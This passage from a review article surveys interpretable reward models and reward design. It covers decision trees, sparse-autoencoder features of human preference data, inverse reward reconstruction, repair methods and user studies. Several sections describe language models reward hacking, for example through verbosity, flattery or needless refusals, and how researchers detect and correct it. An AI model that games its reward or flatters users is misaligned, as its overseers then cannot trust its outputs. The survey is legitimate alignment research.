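Reading the reward function can reveal reward misspecification but can't rule out goal misgeneralization. It is most useful before training, when there is no agent to inspect and a mistake is still easy to correct. A reward tree learned directly from comparisons also has no surrogate gap, because its rules are the reward function. Distilling an existing neural reward model into a tree, which Kalra and Brown propose as future work, would introduce one.

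### Reward models for language models

Kalra and Brown also suggest extending their approach to language models, many of which learn from comparisons too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, which is the agent here, trains to earn a higher score from the reward model. Developers worry about *reward hacking*, in which the language model raises its score without giving better answers, for example by writing longer ones or agreeing with whatever the user says.

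Text has no ready-made features like a cart's position or a pole's angle. One solution is to have people rate each response on a few chosen qualities. Li (2025) used HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people had rated on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and fitted decision trees to predict which of two responses various language models would prefer. The rules are short and use familiar terms, but they can include only those five qualities. If a model favoured flattery, this would appear in the tree as, say, a preference for helpfulness.

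Decision trees can also serve as reward models. The model card *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees* lists a tree-based reward model first on the RewardBench benchmark in January 2025, with a score of 95.4 against 95.1 for the best conventional model. So readable rules needn't reduce accuracy. However, the tree is built on a 27-billion-parameter language model that nobody can read, and the tree's high score doesn't show that it describes any other model's preferences.

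Another approach is to explain scores word by word. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applies SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to a model that predicts which response people chose. In one preferred reply to someone who drank to feel better, LIME gave "calm" a weight of 0.087 and "alcohol" a weight of 0.078. The paper concludes that the model responds to how the reply treats drinking, which single words can't express. A list of weighted words could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the model favors mentions of alcohol.

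### Finding the features in people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the features come from the data. They studied seven widely used sets of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the method takes the difference between the two lists in each pair. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites such a list as a few active features, then learns 32 features for the whole dataset, of which about four are active in any pair.
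2. Another language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the two responses, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it also fits pairs that the model hasn't seen.
3. A simple weighted sum predicts people's choices from the features, with the difference in length as an additional input so that a preference for long answers doesn't pass for something else.

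The features predicted choices with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural reward model reached 0.766. The readable features thus achieved about two thirds of the neural model's improvement over guessing, and the remaining third might include preferences that a developer would want to know about.

Some of the preferences they found were harmless matters of style. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. More worryingly, refusing a request lowered the chance by 31 points, and in the examples voters often chose an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. In HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, people marked down responses that expressed uncertainty, so a language model trained on their choices might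 learn not to express it.

The feature most closely related to agreement with the user was its opposite, a critical stance that emphasises negative consequences. People on Reddit preferred this stance, but raters for the Community Alignment dataset did not. A developer who mixes datasets like these would train the reward model on contradictory judgements.

Even a plainly worded feature can be misread. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

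Movva and colleagues checked their features against reasons some annotators had written. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features inactive in the pair. They caution that the features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

The researchers also tested a correction. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a benchmark of safety questions, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the feature identified the comparisons responsible for the low safety accuracy. The researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected reward, so we don't know how much safer its answers would become. Swapping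 the labels also overrules the voters, which a developer can justify only by appealing to an intended goal that the votes did not express.

Other methods describe choices in sentences from the start. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) compress a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles and use it to look for biases in people's judgements. They test the principles by having a language model make the choices again using only the list. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, which the written principles missed.

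Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, participants saw what the model had inferred about their tastes after each choice, and could remove or change any statement. These edits improved predictions of later choices. The method may be harder to apply to chatbots, because its dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among language models' responses, compared with 14–17% among moral dilemmas, films and wines.

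### Testing and changing the reward model

A reward model trained on people's choices may have learned something other than what a description of those choices captures. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model itself. A language model proposes a rule that the reward model might be using to score responses. The method then rewrites a response to change only the property named in the rule, and checks whether the score changes as the rule predicts. The method uses the results to train the language model to propose better rules.

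He and colleagues used the rules to identify likely biases, wrote new training examples to counteract them, and trained the reward model further. They report that the model became more robust on tests of reward hacking. Unlike switching a light, rewriting a response to make it shorter may also remove information or alter its tone, so a change in score may have more than one explanation.

A developer can also build a reward model out of readable features. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. A developer can see how much each feature contributed to a score and change its weight without retraining the rest. They report better results than conventional reward models achieve. *SparseRM* (2025) takes a similar approach. In its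 example on truthful answering, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement is correct, as one would hope. Another concerned jokes and pranks. That feature might help to detect answers that aren't serious, or it might penalise humour, and a developer can't tell which from the label alone.

### Inferring the reward from a tuned model

Companies often release a language model but keep its reward model private. Some researchers have therefore tried to use inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward from the language model's responses.

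Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a reward model to train two small language models to avoid toxic language. For each, they then fitted a new reward function to score non-toxic responses from the trained model above toxic responses from the same model before this training. They could compare the new functions with the reward model used in training. The new functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than that reward model.

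This test is weaker than it appears. The researchers sorted the responses by toxicity before fitting, so the method could hardly have found that training rewarded something else. The features were also the language model's internal numbers, which have no names, so a developer could use the fitted function to score text but couldn't read it. Eight of the versions produced during fitting did similarly well but assigned quite different rewards, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as an advantage because a developer can choose among them, but the fit doesn't determine which one resembles the original.

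They also used a reconstructed reward to train new models. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. Neither reward had much effect on the larger model, where the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with one and 22.2% with the other. So a reconstructed reward can be good enough to train on even if it isn't readable.

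Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, added the readable part. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the tuned model with several from the model before tuning, and trained a reward function to pick out the tuned one. If the tuned model behaves like a maximum-entropy agent that stays close to the original, the reward that explains its behaviour is

reward = β × log(probability under tuned model / probability under original model) + a constant for each prompt

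where β sets how strongly tuning held the model to its original behaviour. The formula shows what kind of evidence this is. A response gets a high reward if tuning made it more likely, whatever the reason. If the language model misgeneralised, the reconstructed reward will contain the misgeneralised goal. It is best understood as a description of how the agent changed, which may differ from the reward model that changed it. In their experiments the two were similar, with a correlation of at least 0.89, and models trained on the reconstruction were about equally matched with the originals.

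Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and looked for those responsible for reward hacking. They compared each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking with its contribution on ordinary responses. Suppose a feature usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.6 when the model is hacking. That is four standard deviations above its usual contribution, and the method flags anything above two.

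They tested this on overlong answers, needless refusals and an artificial case in which the model overoptimised its reward. The flagged features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision. The method can show which features drive a known fault, but it needs examples of each kind of hacking. A developer who had never noticed that the model flatters its users would have no examples to give it.

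They tried four corrections: leaving the flagged features out of the reward, penalising them, capping their total contribution, and training the model on its own responses that scored well without those features. They report that all four reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of the original. For overlong answers, this is stronger evidence than a plausible label, since changing the feature also changed the behaviour. But it doesn't show that the original reward model relied on the same feature, and a company that trained its next language model on that reward model could get the same fault.

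## Whether readable rules help people set and repair rewards

A designer who finds a suspicious rule still has to choose a repair. There are four main options, and they suit different faults.

| Repair | Fault it fits | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the rules | Bad behaviour in a readable program that will itself act | The original network and the reward function |
| Remove a feature from the inputs | The agent relies on a feature it could do without | The reward function |
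| Add or reweight a reward term | The reward function doesn't express the intended goal, or gives too little guidance for learning | The training situations |
| Change the training situations | Features or goals that should be separate coincided in training | The reward function |

### Quick edits and lasting repairs

Editing is the only one of the four that needs no retraining. Kohler and colleagues changed or added one line in their Pong and Seaquest programs and could run them again immediately. They also used an edit to improve a poor copy of their Tennis agent. No program of up to 64 nodes matched the agent, so they fitted one 32-node program for each side of the net and wrote a rule that switches between them. The combination outscored a single 64-node program.

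Suppose the can-collecting robot tips out its bin because it earns +1 each time a can drops in. The designer distils the network into a readable program, adds a line that forbids tipping, and lets the program control the robot. The tipping stops. A year later, the company fits a better gripper and trains a new network on the old reward function. The designer's edit didn't change that function, so tipping still earns the most and the new network is likely to learn it too.

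Removing a feature works if the agent can do the task without it. A robot that can no longer see its warning light can learn to use the battery charge instead. In CoinRun, the agent needs to see the walls it runs towards, so the designer has to move the coin rather than remove a feature.

If the reward function is at fault, changing it removes the cause, but the designer then has to retrain the agent, and the old tree doesn't describe the retrained agent. The designer also has to distil a new tree and repeat the checks, because a new reward term can introduce a new fault, as it did when the Skiing agent learned to stop between the flags.

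### Rating rules, making repairs and finding faults

The user studies relevant to these repairs are small and measure different things. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods, including SCoBots. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER highest on how well they could detect each feature's importance, see how the policy uses the feature, and check that the agent acts for the right reasons.

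The last rating measures whether people think they can check an agent. They may be wrong, so it is not a direct test of diagnosis. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants could not reliably tell which summaries of an agent contained false statements. Kohler and colleagues already knew that agents playing Pong can come to rely on the opponent's paddle, so they could have tested diagnosis directly by asking the practitioners to find that fault.

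In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) had 13 people repair an agent that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The participants weren't experts in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. The researchers had trained the agent on the game's first level, then built a new level in which it failed at three points. It ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, died when a platform cut short its jump, and jumped in circles forever near a trapped enemy.

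Participants could pause the game and ask why the agent did something or why it didn't do something else. The answer was a sentence with fixed slots for the relevant features, the danger, the action and the short-term goal, followed by a comparison with another action. To correct the agent, a participant changed the features, action and goal in the same sentence. The system then did the following:

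1. It built a small training environment that matched the chosen features.
2. It made the chosen goal the only source of reward there.
3. It had the agent start with the suggested action and then explore, usually until it had reached the goal three times.
4. It copied the resulting policy into every state of the game with the same values for those features.

This correction uses a temporary reward and a temporary training situation to edit the policy. The reward function for the whole game does not change.

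Twelve of the 13 participants got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Eight said they had managed all the changes they wanted. However, the study had no comparison group, and all three faults were visible in play. A second group with the same editing menus but no explanations would have shown whether the explanations helped.

The participants' comments give some indication. Nine preferred to ask only why the agent hadn't taken a particular action. They most often called it useful to be told which feature would have to change for the agent to take that action. The system finds this by trying different feature values on the agent's own policy, so this part of the answer doesn't depend on a surrogate.

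Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the three faults by changing the reward. They trained eight new agents with additional reward terms. Each agent took three to seven hours to train, while a participant's correction took 5 to 30 seconds. Two of the agents still had all three faults. The other six still ran into enemies under coins but had neither of the other faults. The researchers believe that this remaining fault came from the agent's inaccurate estimates of what its actions lead to, and that a misspecified reward caused the other two.

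That conclusion is doubtful because the level contained situations the agent had never seen in training. The agent may simply have lacked experience, and an extra reward term can help an agent learn even if the original reward was sound. Training on the new level with the original reward would have been a better test. The researchers acknowledge that they need a better way to identify the causes.

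Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, came closer to testing diagnosis by planting faults and asking people to find what triggered them. The agent drove a car on a simulated motorway. The researchers made each faulty agent by joining two agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 with another car alongside in the next lane, and then the second took over. In one pair the second agent favoured the top lane, and in the other it tried to hit other cars.

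All 13 participants had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, a tool that shows clips of the agent in situations the user describes through menus. The other five watched clips that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had selected for importance and variety.

In the first task, participants chose the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users identified it, six of them as soon as they looked up the right option. The HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't request a situation, and said they mostly relied on which triggers they had seen most often.

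The second task was harder. Participants knew that the agent was trying to collide with other cars, but had to suggest the trigger themselves and then test their idea. Five of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the trigger at some point, and four gave it as their final answer. Six revised their first idea after watching more clips, which raised four of their scores and lowered none. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the correct answer for a vaguer one.

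The groups are too small for a firm comparison, and one of the researchers sat in on every session. The study also tested clips, and rules might have worked less well here. After the trigger, the agent acts differently in the same traffic, so its behaviour depends on what has already happened. A decision tree that receives only the current state can't represent this, whereas a long enough clip shows the change.

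Participants in these three studies didn't have to write a reward function. The ASQ-IT users learned when the behaviour changed, but a designer would still have to work out whether the reward or the training caused the change. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closer to reward-setting. They let people correct written statements about their own tastes, and the corrections improved predictions of those people's later choices. But they didn't train an agent on the corrected statements, so the study doesn't show whether the corrections would improve its behaviour.

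### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Experts have trouble with rewards too. Shi and Knox (2026) say in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that practitioners commonly design reward functions by trial and error. They cite Booth and colleagues' *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), which lists overfitting as one of the dangers in its subtitle. A designer overfits a reward by adjusting it until one training algorithm does well on one version of the task. The reward may then suit that algorithm's quirks and fail with another algorithm.

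In one of Bates and colleagues' cyber-defence experiments, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step improved results, but only until the researchers corrected and tuned the training algorithm. A designer who had stopped after the first comparison would have kept the shifted reward because of a problem in the algorithm.

Reading an agent's rules could reduce the guesswork in setting and repairing its reward. A low score shows that the reward failed, but a rule such as "stop between the flags" also suggests what the reward is missing. Rules can even give a designer a reason to reject an agent that scores well, as they did in Pong.

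But a designer can also overfit the reward to the tree. Suppose an agent has a fault that none of the designer's changes to the reward will fix, and one tree in five fails to show it because CART happens to split on a harmless feature that nearly always agrees with the one behind the fault. A designer who tries five rewards then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing at least one tree without the fault, and might conclude that the latest change had worked.

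To guard against this, the designer can refit the tree on new samples and test the agent in states where the two features differ. The designer can also reserve a few altered situations and a second training algorithm for one final test. The user studies can't show whether rules would curb overfitting more than they encourage it, because participants didn't tune rewards over repeated training runs.

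### Turning bad actions into a penalty

A readable tree can also become part of the reward function. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) fit a decision tree to examples of an agent's actions that a person has labelled desirable or undesirable. The tree predicts the label from the state and the action. It describes the person's judgements rather than how the agent chooses, so it isn't a surrogate.

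They then train a new agent and check each of its steps with the tree. If the tree classifies a step as undesirable, they multiply a positive reward by a number α between 0 and 1, or divide a negative reward by α. With α = 0.5, a reward of 4 becomes 2, and a reward of −4 becomes −8. A reward of 0 stays 0, so the method doesn't penalize undesirable steps that have no reward.

They tested the method on three tasks, using several values of α. The reductions are approximate.

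| Task | Undesirable behaviour | Reduction in its frequency | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (controls the rate of data sent over a network) | Slowing down although the network is clear | 60% | None, or a gain |
| Traffic lights | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89% | A gain |
| Snake (a game about eating apples) | Turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | A loss of 1.5% |

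The extra training time ranged from about 1% for Snake to as much as 38% for Aurora.

Carmel and Katz also hoped that the trees would explain to engineers what was going wrong. The evidence that they do is weaker, partly because Carmel and Katz read the trees themselves. For Aurora, they had selected the undesirable examples by a rule, that the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all ten recent readings. The tree's main path compares four of these readings with 1.195 and an average of three readings with 1.2, so it recovered a rule that its readers already knew. A harder test would be to have an expert label actions by intuition and see whether the tree helps a colleague predict the expert's labels.

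The choice of features greatly affected how readable the tree was. For the traffic lights, Carmel and Katz first used averages and differences along each lane, which gave a tree of depth 10. When they switched to the kinds of features they had designed for Snake, the depth rose to 20 and the tree was harder to interpret.

The penalty can work even when the cause of the behaviour is unknown. In Snake, moving away from the apple already earned −1, so the original reward discouraged many of these turns, and the agent may not have learned to avoid them. A larger penalty would help whether the problem was in the reward or the learning. Carmel and Katz suggest potential shaping as a possible replacement for their multiplier. That might help an agent that had learned badly, but it couldn't remove a behaviour that was optimal under the original reward.

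Mahmud and colleagues (2023) also use explanations to check and improve a reward function, an approach called explanation-guided reward alignment.

### When the designer is wrong about the environment

A designer's reward depends on what they believe the agent can do and what its actions will lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the repair may have to start with the designer's expectations. Reading a surrogate might not help the supervisor in their example, who mixes up two switches. If she believes the left switch is the safe one, she will expect the rule "press the left switch". The rule gives the action but not its consequence, so she would have to see where the agent ends up to notice her mistake.

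Their method, Expectation Alignment, treats the reward function as a clue to what the designer expects. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot believes that the only way back to base is along the hallway. In fact, builders have blocked the hallway, and the only open route is through the kitchen. The method works in four steps:

1. Find the best policies for the designer's reward in the environment as the designer imagines it.
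2. List the places that none of these policies visits, which the designer may want the robot to avoid, and the places that all of them visit, which may be goals.
3. Look for a policy in the real environment that avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second.
4. If there isn't one, ask the designer about the places that cause the conflict, update the lists and search again.

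The kitchen is on the first list and the hallway is on the second, so no real route satisfies both lists. The robot asks the designer whether it has to avoid the kitchen and whether it has to visit the hallway. If the designer says no to both, the robot goes through the kitchen. If the kitchen is forbidden, the method finds that no acceptable policy exists, and changing the reward could not fix that.

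Mechergui and Sreedharan tested Expectation Alignment on five kinds of grid world. The average number of questions was below five in 16 of the 20 combinations of task and grid size, and the highest average was about 14, on a grid of 121 cells. They compared the method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers the intended reward without asking questions. The policies from that version violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the task and grid. Expectation Alignment guarantees that a policy it returns violates none, provided its information about the designer is right.

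That condition is hard to meet. The experiments gave the method the designer's mistaken picture of the environment and answered its questions from the correct lists of goals and forbidden places. In practice, somebody would have to find out what the designer believes, perhaps by asking the designer to predict the agent's route before watching it. A wrong prediction would point to a mistaken belief about either the agent or its surroundings.

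### Reward design without a surrogate

Other recent methods help with reward design without copying the agent's policy. In *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward function as Python code. An agent trains on this reward, and the language model receives the agent's task score and a record of how each reward component changed during training. It can then adjust a weight, add or remove a component, combine parts of earlier successful versions, or try something different. A search algorithm chooses which earlier version to develop next.

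A record of reward components provides different information from a set of rules. In Skiing, it could have shown the agent collecting the reward for staying near the flags while its game score stayed low, a good reason to suspect that reward. It probably wouldn't have revealed the fault in Pong, where the agent was winning points but watching the wrong paddle.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated robot tasks. For seven of them, they report average scores on a scale where 0 matches training on the task score alone and 1 matches training on a reward written by experts. With GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and an earlier method, Eureka, averaged 2.00. One cabinet task raises both averages a lot, because the experts' reward there was barely better than the task score, so even a small further gain adds a lot on this scale. Without that task, the averages are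 about 1.34 and 1.19.

RF-Agent works by large-scale trial and error. It tried up to 80 reward functions for each of those seven tasks and up to 512 for each of the other ten, with a training run for each. Gao and colleagues retrained agents on the final rewards with five random seeds, which guards against a lucky run. But they used the same training algorithm throughout, so a reward could still be overfitted to that algorithm. The search also relies on the task score, so if the score doesn't match the intended goal, RF-Agent will get better at producing the wrong behaviour.

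*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) starts from what people want and designs the reward without training an agent. Two language models first discuss the task, one as a person affected by it and the other as a facilitator, and produce a short list of measurable features. The method then generates pairs of outcomes, asks which outcome in each pair is better, and sets the features' weights to fit the answers.

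For the can-collecting robot, the choice might be between collecting 12 cans with one rescue and 8 with none. With +1 per can and −3 per rescue, the totals are 9 and 8, so the first option scores higher. A designer who prefers the second learns that the rescue penalty should be greater than 4. A tree might not reveal this error, because the agent's rules may stay the same until the penalty crosses a critical value.

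Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving. The preferences came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people can judge invented outcomes. The method produced rewards closer to the intended one than those a language model wrote directly. Even giving the language model a very detailed description of the intended reward often didn't improve what it wrote.

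Shi and Knox propose a more formal procedure. The designer lists the objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both matter because they save time, so the reward can use trip duration. The designer then draws a diagram of which measurable quantities affect which others, and an algorithm picks the lowest-cost set that covers the objectives. Finally, the designer compares invented outcomes. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possible weights, which keeps the number of questions small. The work is theoretical. Knox is also an author of the other procedure and of the study by Booth and colleagues, so the three aren't independent.

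Designers can still choose the wrong quantities. Shi and Knox give peak acceleration as a possible measure of collisions. An emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a high peak, so an agent penalised for high peaks might learn to brake too gently. Comparing outcomes wouldn't expose this problem if the designer assumed that every high peak meant a crash. Rules distilled from the trained agent might expose it, for instance by showing that the agent brakes gently even when an obstacle is close. Designers could therefore compare outcomes to check the weights before training and use a surrogate to look for unexpected behaviour afterwards.

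### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give every participant the same agents, the same time and the same number of training runs, and vary only the help they receive. One group would see recordings and scores. A second would also get the record of reward components, and a third would get rules distilled from the agent in place of that record. A fourth would get plausible rules from a different agent. If the fourth group did as well as the third, the benefit would come from something other than the content of the rules, perhaps from people spending more time thinking about the agent.

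The agents should include some with misspecified rewards, some that misgeneralised from sound rewards, and some with no fault, to measure false alarms. A few of the faultless agents should come with misleading surrogate trees, to measure how often these lead people to rewrite a good reward. Participants would say what they think is wrong before attempting a repair, so researchers could separate correct diagnoses from lucky fixes.

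To judge a repaired reward, researchers would train several new agents on it, some with a second algorithm, and measure how well the agents achieve the intended goal in situations the participants never saw. With 100 participants and five agents for each, this would take 500 training runs.

The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, is a cheaper measure. It ranks a set of recorded runs by the repaired reward and by the intended one, then compares the rankings:

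coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four runs make six pairs, so if one pair is in the opposite order, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if all the runs are complete and start in the same state. This is an advantage because potential shaping doesn't affect which policies are best either.

The result depends on which runs go into the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from agents being trained on the intended reward. Such agents may never attempt the behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. If no recorded robot tips out its bin, a reward that favours tipping could still get a perfect coefficient. The recorded runs should therefore include some from agents trained on the participants' own rewards.

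The test would also need many more people than the earlier studies had. If half of the participants repaired the reward with recordings alone and 70% did so with rules, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. ASQ-IT's fault-finding study had groups of eight and five. Researchers would need fewer people if each one repaired the rewards of several agents, but participants might get better with practice, so the order of the agents would have to vary.
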